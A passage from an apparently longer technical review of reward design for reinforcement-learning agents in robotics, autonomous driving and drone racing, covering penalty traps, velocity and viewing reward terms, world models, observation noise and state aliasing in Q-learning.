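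Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward. But the final minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and about twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed on the target longer. Vasan and colleagues also scored all the policies with the guiding reward. The minimum-time policies matched the policies trained on that reward in the easy task and beat them in the hard one, so training on the guiding reward had evidently failed to find the best policy for it.

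However, the agents also differed in how their training episodes ended, which may explain part of the difference in results. Minimum-time episodes ended only when the fingertip was almost motionless on the target, so those agents had to learn to stop there. The others trained in fixed-length episodes without this requirement. On two real robot arms, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than policies trained with a guiding reward, though they again stayed on target longer.

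A constant reward of −1 gives the agent no information about which direction to move in until it has reached the goal by chance. Vasan and colleagues therefore counted how often an untrained policy, which chooses its actions at random, reached the goal in 20,000 steps. The agent learned better with tasks and time limits that produced more hits, and they concluded that about ten hits were enough for their algorithm. At that rate, one step in 2,000 reaches the goal, so with mini-batches of 256 steps, about one update in eight includes a step that reaches the goal.

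The time limit affects this number. A camera-guided robot arm averaged 12.6 hits with a limit of 3 seconds and 13.0 with 6 seconds, but only 7.8 with 30 seconds. A long limit gives the arm more time to find the target, but also more time to stay stuck in an unhelpful position. A designer can adjust the limit without changing what counts as success. With limits chosen this way, four different robots learned to reach targets from camera images within hours. The count is an easy test to run before training, but the threshold of ten depends on the algorithm and its settings, and these were all reaching tasks.

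### Speeding, stopping and hesitating

Speed rewards can also produce reckless driving. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) trained a car in simulated highway traffic. When they gave high speed a large weight, the car only accelerated and soon crashed. When they rewarded any positive speed, the car avoided collisions but became too cautious. They settled on a smaller reward for accelerating or driving at maximum speed, plus a collision penalty and a bonus for driving in the right-hand lane.

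The study was small and described the failed rewards only briefly, but the arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. A reward for accelerating or driving at top speed gives nothing to a car that follows slower traffic at a safe distance, so that car has little future reward to lose in a crash. If each step at top speed earns 5 and a crash subtracts 1, a car that drives at top speed for ten steps and then crashes gets 49. A car that follows traffic and finds a clear road for only five steps gets 25. A reward proportional to distance would narrow this gap, because the car that follows traffic would earn something at every step.

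Rewards made only of penalties fail in the opposite way, by favoring inaction. Jaeger and colleagues discuss an earlier driving reward that penalized collisions and leaving the road but gave nothing for progress. If other drivers react to the car, the best policy under this reward is to park. The agent in that study still learned to drive because it also trained by imitating human drivers, and because the traffic around it replayed recorded journeys, so other cars would run into it if it stood still.

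A penalty can have nearly the same effect when the reward does include the task. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) added a penalty for large actions to fifteen standard simulated tasks. The original reward was between 0 and 1 at each step, and the penalty at full weight was also at most 1. Before an agent has learned to run, moving earns almost nothing and still incurs the penalty, so keeping still earns more than practising. At full weight, agents trained on the combined reward failed to learn several tasks at all, including running with a two-legged walker and spinning an object with a robotic finger, and earned most of their reward by avoiding the penalty.

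Freitag and colleagues found that the order of training could prevent this. They first trained agents on the task reward alone, and added the penalty only once the agents had made enough progress. This did as well as or better than training on the full reward from the start in almost every task. Erasing the network's weights at the changeover removed most of the benefit, whereas erasing the stored experience made little difference. The benefit came from already having a policy that could do the task. The method had no effect on tasks that the agent could not learn from the simple reward.

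### Where extra terms help

Shaped rewards do not always create traps. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal) compared two kinds of reward on 29 simulated tasks. The simple task reward measured only success, while experts had designed the shaped heuristic reward to make learning easier. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the task reward was progress alone. The heuristic reward added terms for staying alive, keeping upright and facing the right way, and a penalty for effort.

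They judged every policy by its task return, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and a policy trained on the heuristic reward scored about 1. The table gives the average over the middle half of the runs.

| What PPO learned from | Scaled task return |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 |
| Sum of both | 0.84 |
| Task reward with potential-based shaping | 0.02 |
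| Adaptive combination of both (HEPO) | 1.13 |

Training on the task reward alone was far worse, even though the researchers measured performance by that same reward. Potential-based shaping did not help. Lee and colleagues point out that its guarantee applies to the best policy, not to the one an agent reaches after limited training. A reward that doesn't quite match the goal can lead to a better policy in the available time.

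The result applies less directly to speed rewards than to rewards for success. In 24 of the 29 tasks, a robot hand or arm had to manipulate an object, and the task reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A robot hand that moves at random will rarely unscrew a bottle cap, so the agent seldom receives any reward. Progress rewards are more informative because even a small movement forward earns something. The average of 0.17 is therefore not a good measure of how well progress rewards work.

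HEPO, which Lee and colleagues proposed, trains two policies side by side. The first learns from the heuristic reward alone, and the second learns from the heuristic reward plus (1 + α) times the task reward. If the second policy has a lower task return than the first, α rises, which gives the task reward more weight. If it has a higher return, α falls. This reduces the risk that the agent pursues the heuristic reward at the expense of the task.

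The quality of the heuristic reward still matters. Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students to write heuristic rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. When PPO learned from these rewards alone, five beat the benchmark's heuristic, with scaled returns of about 1.5 to 1.6. Three scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and four scored zero. Two of those four had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. HEPO improved the results for nine of the twelve rewards but could not make up for the flaws in the worst.

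Humanoid robots are another case in which designers keep some extra terms, though fewer than before. Rewards for humanoid walking have often had more than 20. In December 2025, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, reduced these to a set of fewer than ten, which covered:

- following the commanded speed and turning rate
- lifting the feet to a suitable height
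- avoiding extreme joint positions
- keeping the feet parallel and uncrossed
- staying up, with a small reward for every step
- keeping the torso upright
- avoiding abrupt changes in action.

An episode ended if anything other than a foot touched the ground. The penalties began small and grew as the robot learned to stay up longer, much as in the two-stage training of Freitag and colleagues. With this reward, two models of humanoid robot learned in simulation to walk on rough ground under random pushes. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the resulting controllers ran on real robots.

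Most of the remaining terms concern how the robot moves, so this short reward is still shaped by the usual definition. The task also differs from running as fast as possible, because the robot has to follow changing commands, including commands to stand still. Seo and colleagues compared three learning algorithms using the short reward. Their experiments show that fewer than ten terms can be enough, but not that a longer reward would have done worse, or which terms the robot could do without.

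### What the agent needs besides the reward

Varied training prevents an agent from relying on the details of one situation. CARLA comes with only a few hand-made dangerous situations. Jaeger and colleagues thought an agent would overfit if it met these repeatedly, so they wrote a program to generate random routes and place up to ten such situations along each. Seo and colleagues varied the friction, the robot's mass and the delay before each action. The variation has limits in both cases. For example, Jaeger and colleagues tested their CARLA policies only in the towns used for training.

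Termination has to take away reward that the agent would otherwise have earned. The car in the earlier example earns 2 per step and has a return of 200 if it never crashes. A beginner that crashes with a probability of 10% at each step can expect only 2 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 18. The agent therefore loses more reward by crashing as it improves, without any adjustment by the designer.

A fixed crash penalty of 100 was enough to keep the expert off the risky shortcut, but it makes parking better than driving for the beginner, who earns 2 per step of driving and loses an average of 10 to crashes. Driving becomes the better choice only when the risk falls below 2% per step. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small for this reason. On a 1-kilometre route, a penalty of 1 equals the reward for 10 metres of progress, so even a poor driver gains by trying. Freitag and colleagues likewise found that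 penalizing a mobile robot for collisions mainly hindered its exploration and did not improve the final policy.

Termination also stops working when there is no more reward to lose. Jaeger and colleagues met this problem in nuPlan, a simulator that uses recorded traffic in 15-second scenes. A car that finished its route early could earn nothing more, and their agents drove aggressively to make quick progress. To fix this, they awarded 60% of the attainable reward for lasting to the end of the scene and left 40% to the original reward. The resulting policy scored about 91 out of 100, the best of the learned planners in their main comparison, but progress was no longer its main source of reward.

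Exploration depends on the task as much as on the algorithm. Heess and colleagues note that a walker has to clear some hurdles by chance before it can learn to jump, and that it almost never will if they are all tall. In their test, a walker trained on courses where the hurdles grew gradually improved faster than one trained on courses that mixed low and high hurdles, and it did better on both low and tall ones.

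The starting situation can determine whether a local optimum matters. For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues also tried a reward that added separate terms for progress, safe distance, speed limits and comfort. Together with twice as much training data, it raised the score to between 93 and 94. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same kind of reward made driving worse, because a parked car could earn every reward except the one for progress. In nuPlan, each scene begins with the car already moving at the speed of the human driver who recorded it, so the agent experiences driving whether or not it has learned to start moving.

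The amount of data needed varies widely. At ten decisions per second, 300 million steps amount to almost a year of continuous driving. Parallel simulators on one machine with eight graphics processors produced them in a week, which a physical car could not do. The real robots of Vasan and colleagues needed only hours, but on much simpler tasks chosen so that random movement would often succeed. The algorithm may matter too. PPO learns from rewards added up over many steps, and Jaeger and colleagues warn that algorithms that rely on step-by-step predictions, such as soft actor-critic, might have more difficulty with a reward that provides little guidance. Vasan and colleagues did use soft actor-critic with an even less informative reward, but only where the goal was easy to reach.

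More data also allowed the driving agent to use a better observation. Jaeger and colleagues extended its view from 30 to 78 metres ahead and from 8 to 50 metres behind, and showed it the planned route only at junctions. After 10 million steps, collisions with other vehicles had fallen by about a third, but the car took more wrong turns and its driving score dropped from 41 to 31. The wider view was still important for scores above 50, which took much more training to reach. With the narrower view, fast cars sometimes appeared too late for any policy to avoid them.

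## What the reward can leave out and the observation cannot

The driving planner needed a wider view of the road, which no change to its reward could have supplied. Conversely, designers sometimes add a reward term for something the agent only needs to observe. For example, an engineer who wants a machine to come to rest at a target usually rewards it for being close and penalizes it for high velocity. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, removed velocity from the reward in seven simulated tasks, and then from the observation as well. "Zeroth-order" refers to positions and angles, as opposed to velocities.

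### Learning to brake from a reward for position

The velocity penalty comes from older methods that use a known model of the machine to calculate a whole trajectory in advance. Those methods can need the penalty because the solver uses the curvature of the cost to choose its next step, and a cost that ignores velocity is flat in some directions. Zhang, Wang and Gao ran such a solver on the Pendubot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at its base. Without a velocity penalty, the calculated trajectories hardly ever held the pendulum upright. With the best penalty, they held it upright for an average of 3.8 seconds.

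PPO works differently. It tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, so a reward for position can teach braking if braking leads to better positions later. The simplest example in the study is a double integrator, which one can picture as a cart on a line:

q′ = q + v, v′ = v + a.

Here q is the cart's position, v its velocity and a the action. The reward is −q², so the cart should stop at 0.

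Suppose the cart is at position 2 with velocity −2. Whatever it does, its reward in this step is −4 and its next position is 0. If it brakes with a = 2, it stays at 0 and loses nothing more. If it coasts with a = 0, it overshoots to −2 a step later and loses another 4, even if it then recovers as fast as possible. With γ = 0.99, braking earns 0.99² × 4 = 3.92 more discounted reward than coasting, although velocity does not appear in the reward.

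PPO learns from this difference through the advantage, A(q, v, a) = Q(q, v, a) − V(q, v), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. If the reward r(q) depends only on position, then

Q(q, v, a) = r(q) + γ E[V(q′, v′) | a].

V(q, v) is the average of Q over the policy's own actions, so it contains the same r(q), and the subtraction removes it:

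A(q, v, a) = γ { E[V(q′, v′) | a] − average over the policy's actions a′ of E[V(q′, v′) | a′] }.

Only the action's effect on the value of the next state remains. That value depends on velocity, because velocity determines where the machine goes next. For a cart that acts optimally, V(0, 0) is 0 but V(0, −2) is −3.96.

A penalty on the current velocity would also cancel, since the current action cannot change it. But the penalty gives feedback one step earlier than a position reward, because an action changes the cart's velocity after one step and its position only after two. The algebra therefore shows that a position reward favours braking, but not how easily PPO learns from it.

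Zhang, Wang and Gao tested each policy for 600 steps from 128 starting conditions, or 640 for the humanoid. A trial succeeded if the machine's position error and speed were ever within set limits at the same time. For the pendulums, each link had to be within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright and turning more slowly than 0.5 radians per second. The time held is the longest unbroken period within those limits, averaged over the trials. The table gives the averages for five training runs without a velocity penalty.

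| Task | Success rate | Time held (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot: swing up a two-link pendulum with a motor at its middle joint | 1.00 | 8.13 |
| Pendubot: the same with a motor at its base | 0.97 | 7.00 |
| Cartpole: swing up a pole on a cart | 1.00 | 7.81 |
| Double cart pendulum: swing up two linked poles on a cart | 1.00 | 8.88 |
| Quadcopter: fly to a point and hover | 0.89 | 10.09 |
| Franka: move a seven-joint arm to a target and stop | 0.87 | 14.86 |
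| Humanoid: go to a target and stand still | 1.00 | 6.74 |

The holding times show that the machines stopped at the target rather than passing through it. But in six of the tasks, each run took about 5.7 billion steps, roughly nineteen times as many as the best CARLA driving agent had, so a small velocity penalty might still help an agent with less experience. A position-only reward is also not always simple. The humanoid's reward had separate terms for distance and standing posture, in addition to those inherited from the standard task.

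### Large velocity penalties

Zhang, Wang and Gao then subtracted β times the squared velocity from the reward and varied β. Small weights did little harm, but at the largest weight Acrobot and the double cart pendulum never succeeded. The Franka arm's holding time fell from 14.86 to 1.46 seconds, and the humanoid's from 6.74 to 0.09.

Part of the problem was in the critic, the network that predicts V. The Pendubot's position reward ranges from 1 when it is upright to −11 when it hangs straight down. With β = 1, one link turning at 10 radians per second lowers the reward by 100 in one step. Because the critic learns by minimizing squared error, one prediction that is off by 1,000 counts as much as a million predictions that are off by 1. A few fast spins can therefore dominate its training and make its predictions worse for ordinary states.

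Practitioners often limit extreme rewards, and this gives one reason it helps. Zhang, Wang and Gao capped the squared-velocity term at 4 and left the position reward unchanged. The table compares single training runs, with β = 1 in the last two rows. The critic's error is the mean squared difference between its predictions and the returns that PPO estimated from experience.

| Reward | Pendubot, time held (s) | Pendubot, critic's error | Franka, time held (s) | Franka, critic's error |
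|---|---|---|---|---|
| No velocity penalty | 6.87 | 320 | 14.58 | 0.5 |
| Uncapped penalty | 0.02 | 26,500,000 | 0.01 | 1,090 |
| Capped penalty | 5.72 | 1,040 | 9.46 | 149 |

Experiments with five runs per setting showed a similar recovery. However, besides helping the critic, the cap reduces the penalty for fast movement, which a pendulum needs to swing up. With a heavy uncapped penalty, an agent may get more reward by hardly moving, as the beginners did in the experiments of Freitag and colleagues. The comparison does not show which of these two effects explains the recovery. In both tasks, the runs with no penalty held the target longest.

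### Taking velocity out of the observation

In the next experiment, the reward for position stayed the same, but the policy no longer observed velocity. The Pendubot's holding time fell from 7.00 seconds to 0.0002, and its success rate from 0.97 to 0.01. The quadcopter never succeeded. The double cart pendulum still met the limits at some moment in 99.5% of trials, but its holding time fell from 8.88 seconds to 0.02 because it swung straight past the target. Cartpole held slightly longer, for 0.63 seconds, with a success rate of 0.76.

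The cart example shows why a policy needs the velocity. The best action is a = −q − 2v. At position 2 with velocity −2, the cart should brake with a = 2. At position 2 and at rest, it should accelerate towards the target with a = −2. A policy that observes only position must take the same action in both situations. If they are equally common, its best compromise is a = 0, which is wrong in both. At a = 0, experience from one situation pushes the action up as much as experience from the other pushes it down, so learning stops. The right behaviour would still get the highest reward, but this policy can't produce it because it can't tell the two situations apart.

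Zhang, Wang and Gao also proved a general result about policies that have no memory and observe only positions. If such a policy's action is a continuously differentiable function of position, the policy cannot make the target asymptotically stable. Asymptotic stability means that a machine starting close enough to the target stays near it and settles there. The theorem assumes that nothing outside the policy damps the machine's motion near the target, and that a policy with access to both position and velocity could stabilize the machine. The second assumption excludes tasks that are impossible even with access to velocity.

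The proof is about volume. Imagine a plane with position on one axis and velocity on the other, and a small cloud of starting points around the target. If the machine settles from all of them, the cloud must shrink to a single point. For a machine with one coordinate and unit mass, the equations of motion are

dq/dt = v, dv/dt = g(q),

where g combines the policy's force with any other force that depends on position. The relative rate at which the cloud's area changes is ∂v/∂q + ∂g(q)/∂v. Both terms are zero, since v is a separate variable from q and g does not depend on v. The cloud can stretch and turn, but it cannot shrink. A policy that observes velocity can add a damping force −cv, which makes the rate −c, so the cloud does shrink. The full proof uses momentum in place of velocity and covers any number of joints and motors.

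Under the theorem, a machine can reach the target, as the double cart pendulum did, but cannot settle there. Settling requires some part of the system to respond to velocity, though that part need not be the learned policy. This explains why removing velocity from the observation did much less harm in two tasks. The Franka arm's holding time fell only from 14.86 to 11.54 seconds, and the humanoid's from 6.74 to 5.28. The Franka arm has a lower-level controller that moves its joints to the positions set by the policy and adds damping. The humanoid loses energy through contact with the ground.

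Memory is another way round the theorem. The cart can recover its velocity exactly from its last two positions and its last action:

v = q − q_previous + a_previous.

Estimating velocity from the difference between two position readings works less well when the readings are noisy, because the difference contains both errors. If each reading has an independent random error of 1 centimetre and there are 50 readings per second, the velocity estimate has an error of about 0.7 metres per second. A policy then has to combine more than two readings, which requires a longer memory.

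### A reward that leaves out part of the goal

A position reward can still leave out too much. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of the Franka arm's hand, but the arm has seven joints, so it can swing its elbow while its hand stays still, as a person can with one hand flat on a table.

Zhang, Wang and Gao compared two rewards for the arm. The full reward depended on the hand's position and on how far all seven joints were from a target posture. The partial reward depended only on the hand's position and orientation. In both cases the policy observed every joint's position and velocity.

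Without a velocity penalty, the partial reward did far worse. The arm still brought its hand to the right place, but its joints kept moving, and they were slow enough to pass the test in only 9% of time steps, compared with 76% under the full reward. Swinging the elbow did not affect the present reward or any later one, so PPO did not train the arm to stop. Adding a velocity penalty with a weight of just 0.001 fixed this. The joints were then slow enough 78% of the time, and the arm held its target for 15.13 seconds, about as long as under the full reward.

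Here the observation was complete, but the reward gave the same return to an arm that stopped and an arm that kept drifting. A speed reward likewise doesn't distinguish a comfortable ride from an uncomfortable one. A very small penalty can separate behaviours that otherwise earn the same return. It doesn't have to outweigh the main term, so it carries little of the risk of a large penalty.

### Learning where to look

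When an agent observes through a camera, its movements determine what it sees. A racing drone, for example, has to fly through gates in a set order with a camera fixed to its body. If it tilts to accelerate or turns too late, the next gate can leave the picture, so designers have often added a reward for pointing the camera at that gate.

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation*, used such a reward for a drone that flew at up to 40 kilometres per hour. It equals

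0.025 exp(−δ⁴),

where δ is the angle between the camera's axis and the direction of the next gate. The reward for progress was 0.5 per metre, so a step spent looking straight at the gate was worth as much as 5 centimetres of progress. This bonus is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best.

Geles and colleagues did not train their camera-based policy without the viewing reward, but they did add the reward to an earlier policy that received the drone's exact position and velocity and so did not need a camera. In simulation, lap times rose from 3.60 to 4.82 seconds on a figure-eight track and from 3.48 to 5.07 seconds on a more complicated one, but hardly changed on an ellipse. The drone also flew closer to the centres of the gates. Because they introduced penalties for large and abrupt control commands at the same time, the viewing reward may account for only part of the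 slowdown.

In *Learning Perception-Aware Agile Flight in Cluttered Environments*, Song, Shi and colleagues (2022) directly tested a reward for keeping a drone facing its direction of flight. They trained a teacher with PPO, giving it the drone's exact state and an obstacle-free path to follow. A student then learned to copy the teacher's actions from depth images and the drone's velocity and orientation. In the most difficult environment, they trained both teacher and student with and without the reward.

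| Teacher's reward | Teacher: success, time | Student: success, time |
|---|---|---|
| Without viewing term | 100%, 7.78 s | 70%, 7.66 s |
| With viewing term | 100%, 8.52 s | 100%, 8.34 s |

The viewing reward made the flights slower but prevented the student's failures. Without it, the teacher gained nothing by looking ahead because it received the safe path as input. The student didn't receive the path and could only copy a teacher that didn't look. An agent that learns from its own images benefits from looking ahead even without this reward, because it flies worse when it looks the wrong way.

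Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Fly*, trained an agent of this kind. It received only colour images of 64 × 64 pixels, and its reward had no viewing term. At each step it earned

(distance to the gate before − distance after) − 0.01‖ω‖,

where ω is the drone's rate of rotation. Passing a gate gave +10 and a collision −4. The rotation penalty started at zero and grew only after the agent had begun to fly well, much like the gradual penalties that Seo and colleagues used for humanoid walking.

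The agent learned to race on three simulated tracks and kept its camera on the gates. The explanation is similar to the one for braking. Turning the camera earns no immediate reward, but a drone that can locate itself will make more progress afterwards, so the turn has a positive advantage.

A simpler possibility is that a drone flying towards a gate will tend to face it anyway. To test their own explanation, Romero and colleagues placed two extra gates beside the figure-eight track and trained another policy. The drone did not have to fly through the extra gates, and looking at them earned no reward. Under the new policy, the drone still divided its view between these gates and the ones on the course. This suggests that it was using gates as landmarks, but the evidence is a plot of camera directions on one track, and Romero and colleagues did not measure how much looking at the gates improved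 the flying.

### Memory and world models

The agent of Romero and colleagues also had the advantage of a memory. They trained it with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model, a set of networks that predict what will follow each action. The world model compresses each image into a short code and combines it with a running memory of earlier images and actions. From these it predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode will end. The policy trains on 16-step sequences of these predictions, then flies in the simulator to collect new data for the world model.

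A viewing reward makes the drone lose sight of the gate less often, and memory helps it get through the moments when it still does. The policy of Geles and colleagues had a memory of only its last three actions, and its success rate dropped sharply when no gate was visible for several frames. They suggested giving it a longer memory.

PPO and soft actor-critic, trained on the same images and reward, learned no useful flying in 20 million steps. The missing viewing reward is probably not the reason. Geles and colleagues trained PPO successfully from camera input, but they used 400 million steps, simplified images showing only the gate edges, and a critic that received the drone's exact state. When they removed the exact state from the critic's input, PPO failed on all three tracks even with the viewing reward. The critic's observations during training were more important than that reward term.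 DreamerV3 needed fewer steps, but training took about 240 hours.

*Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (Krinner, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2025) also trained a drone from images without a viewing reward. Its world model learned to reconstruct the drone's exact state from the images, using the state from the simulator as the target during training. On a simulated figure-eight track, the drone completed every test, averaging 3.77 seconds per lap. PPO with an exact-state critic and the same reward succeeded in 44% of tests, at 4.62 seconds per lap, after at most 10 million steps. The drone had trouble getting from the third gate to the fourth because it tended to overshoot and then could not see the fourth.

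In the real-world flights of both studies, a computer rendered the images from the drone's tracked position. The aerodynamics were real, but the policy never received a blurred or badly lit camera image. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) used the drone's own camera. A separate network marked which pixels belonged to gates, and the policy received this mask together with the drone's rotation rates and motor speeds. The reward function encouraged progress and passing near the centre of each gate, and penalised rapid rotation. It had no viewing term, but the drone again learned to face the gates.

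The reward had no collision penalty either. Verraest and colleagues found that such a penalty made learning harder and added nothing, because a crash already ended the episode and lost the agent its future reward. Similarly, Krinner and colleagues found that their agent struggled when they penalized abrupt actions from the start of training, but learned well when they introduced the penalty halfway through.

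*SkyDreamer* also shows how much a model with memory can reconstruct from incomplete observations. Its policy had no direct reading of position or velocity, but in simulation the world model estimated position to within about 10 to 15 centimetres and velocity to within about 0.5 metres per second. The world model could also infer properties of the drone itself. During one real flight, a failing battery reduced the maximum motor speed by about 30%, lower than any value in the training data. The world model tracked the decline, and the drone adjusted its path and finished all five laps.

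On some of the tracks, the drone saw almost the same image at two places where it had to fly in different directions. A reward cannot help a policy that cannot tell the two places apart. Verraest and colleagues therefore gave the policy the positions of the next few gates and used the world model's position estimate to decide when to advance to the next gate in the list.

The drone completed 75 laps on small tracks without a crash, at up to 13 metres per second, excluding one flight that ended early because the position estimate failed to register a gate. On a larger track it reached 21 metres per second and completed five of six flights. The other flight used a drone whose camera was mounted at an angle outside the training range. The policy tolerated ragged and incomplete masks, but the team had to cover one part of the room that the network consistently mistook for a gate.

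Verraest and colleagues compared five image-based racing systems. The two from 2024 had viewing rewards. The three later ones, including their own, did not, but they also switched to world models with memory. None of the three studies tested its agent with a viewing reward added, so they show that a drone can learn where to look without one, but not that the reward wouldn't help.

### Where designers still add viewing terms

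Some recent systems keep such terms even though their policies have information about the past. *PerchRL* (2026) describes a system that lands a drone on a tilted, moving platform, which becomes completely unobservable once it leaves the camera's view. The policy therefore receives a number that falls as the last sighting grows older, and also earns rewards for keeping the platform in view. The argument for the extra rewards is that the number alone doesn't specify how to balance searching against landing. In principle the landing reward already determines that balance, since a drone that cannot find the platform is less likely to land on it. But the landing reward may come long after the search, while a viewing reward is immediate.

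Azad, Huang and Li (2026), in *ClearNav*, report better results from adding reward terms when training a policy with memory. Their drone flies among obstacles with a depth camera that covers 89 degrees, and it often crashed by moving sideways into obstacles outside the camera's view. The added terms were a heading target that points the camera ahead along the route, and penalties for sideways speed and for speed near obstacles. Over 2,304 simulated flights in new scenes, the success rate rose from 90.3% to 97.1% and the collision rate fell from 8.2% to 2.9%, even though the drone flew faster.

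These figures do not show that the viewing terms were responsible, because the improved policy had also trained with a wider range of speeds. When Azad and colleagues added only the penalty for speed near obstacles, and gave both policies the same commanded speeds, success on four of the scenarios rose from 90.6% to 97.2%, about as large a gain as the whole package produced. They did not test the heading target or the sideways penalty separately.

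The training method may also make looking harder to learn. Azad and colleagues calculated directly how each action would change the drone's later movement and its distance from obstacles, and used this to adjust the policy, rather than relying on trial and error. As they describe it, the calculation includes the drone's motion, the distances and the reward, but not the camera images. The policy can therefore learn from it that slowing down prevents a crash, but not that turning the camera would have revealed the obstacle. With such a method, an explicit reward for looking may be necessary even when looking would, in principle, already increase the task reward.

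## Random observation noise and whether learning converges

Most of the agents described so far trained on exact, though sometimes incomplete, readings. Real sensors also make random errors. These errors can change which behaviour earns the most reward and make that behaviour harder to learn.

### How noise can teach caution

Suppose a car earns a reward of v at every step and then crashes with probability p, which ends the episode. Its value is the reward for the present step plus the discounted value of carrying on if it survives:

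V = v + γ(1 − p)V, and therefore V = v / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The car can drive fast (v = 10) or slowly (v = 6). It never crashes at either speed when its readings are accurate, but noisy readings sometimes make it misjudge its position, and it has less time to correct the mistake at high speed. Suppose noise raises the crash risk to 2% per step for fast driving and 0.1% for slow driving.

| Discount factor | Readings | Value of driving fast | Value of driving slowly |
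|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Accurate | 1,000 | 600 |
| 0.99 | Noisy | 336 | 546 |
| 0.5 | Accurate | 20 | 12 |
| 0.5 | Noisy | 19.6 | 12.0 |

With γ = 0.99, noise reverses the ranking of fast and slow driving, just as it made the risky shortcut a bad choice. An agent that trains with the noise can learn from the speed reward to slow down. An agent that trains on accurate readings learns to drive fast, and if noise is added later, its value is 336 instead of 546. These results assume that the reward measures the car's true speed, whatever the policy sees.

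With γ = 0.5, fast driving still has the higher value even with the noise. Rewards more than a few steps away count for little, so losing them in a crash barely lowers that value. A designer could subtract a penalty C for each crash, which changes the value to (v − pC) / (1 − γ(1 − p)). Slow driving is then better only if C is more than about 205, or twenty times the reward for a step of fast driving. Without a penalty, slow driving is better only if the discount factor is above about 0.973.

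The amount of noise in training also matters. With γ = 0.99 and the slow car's risk still at 0.1%, driving fast remains the better choice until its risk exceeds about 0.84% per step. An agent that trains with much weaker noise than it later encounters can therefore learn the wrong speed.

Even with the right noise, the agent has to learn from experience that slow driving earns more on average. About one fast run in five lasts long enough to earn more than 546, the average for slow driving. A few of these lucky runs can make fast driving look better, so the agent has to average over many runs.

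### States that look alike

Averaging doesn't help if the agent mixes samples from different states. Noise makes states harder to tell apart, and in the extreme case, called aliasing, two or more states always produce the same observation. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) used an example with only two states to show how much aliasing can harm learning.

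The two states, A and B, are like road junctions that look identical. At A, turning left earns 1 and leads to B, while turning right earns −1 and loops back to A. At B, turning right earns 1 and leads to A, while turning left earns −1 and loops back to B. With γ = 0.99, the returns are as follows.

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Recognize the junction and turn the right way | 100 |
| Alternate between left and right | 98 or more |
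| Toss a coin at each junction | 0 on average |
| Always turn the same way | −98 or less |

A car that always turns left earns at most one reward of 1 before it gets stuck at B. Choosing each turn by coin toss is much better, and in the long run no other memoryless policy beats it. In a fully observed MDP, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so an algorithm can safely ignore random ones. Singh and colleagues proved that this is no longer true when states look alike. If the rewards are R and −R instead of 1 and −1, the best deterministic memoryless policy falls short of the fully informed one by 2γR / (1 − γ), a gap that grows without limit as R grows.

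Ordinary sensor noise lies between perfect observation and aliasing. If the car's sensor identifies the junction correctly 80% of the time, trusting it gives an average reward of 0.6 per step. But a car that remembers its last turn doesn't need the sensor, because a left turn always leads to B and a right turn always leads to A.

The reward in this example ranks the right behaviour highest, but Q-learning can still fail badly. For each observation o and action a, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(o, a) towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate at the next observation. Singh and colleagues proved that these estimates converge if the agent explores with a fixed random policy. The limit is an average over the states that look alike, weighted by how often the agent visited each one while exploring.

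Suppose the car explores by turning left 80% of the time. It then makes 80% of its decisions at B, where a right turn is correct. A right turn earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average and a left turn −0.6. Because the update values later right turns at the same average of 0.6, the estimate for turning right converges to 0.6 / (1 − 0.99) = 60, while the estimate for turning left converges to 58.8. The car therefore learns to always turn right, which leaves it stuck at A with an actual return of −98 or less.

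If the agent then explores mostly with right turns, it spends most of its time at A, and the same calculation favours turning left. An agent that keeps switching to the action with the higher estimate can go back and forth between two bad policies indefinitely. So learning may converge to a poor policy or fail to converge, even though the reward is exact and every state has an obviously correct action.

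*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) proves that Q-learning with regularization, such as a bonus for keeping the policy random, also converges under a fixed exploration policy, and that the limit again depends on that policy. But the learned policy gives the better-looking action a higher probability instead of choosing it every time, which limits the loss. In the junction example, with a regularization strength of 1, the biased exploration produces a policy that turns right 77% of the time and loses about 0.29 per step, compared with 1 for always turning right.

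One-step updates can also go wrong when rewards come late. Singh and colleagues describe a case, due to Sutton, in which two situations lead to places that look identical. From one place the agent reliably goes on to a reward of 2, and from the other it does not. TD(0), which evaluates a policy by comparing each estimate with the next one, gives both situations the same value because both lead to the same observation. Averaging the total reward of whole episodes gives the correct values.

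Algorithms that receive the same reward and observations may still perform differently. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that Q-learning often does poorly when observations are incomplete, whereas sarsa(λ), which relies more on total reward, often does very well. Littman proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no method is likely to do it efficiently in every case.

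Aliased states, which look the same to the agent, also make it less clear what counts as the best policy. Singh and colleagues constructed examples in which no memoryless policy has the highest value in every state, because an action that helps the agent in one state hurts it in another that looks the same. They recommended judging policies by average reward per step, which does not depend on where the agent starts.

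### How much memory is enough

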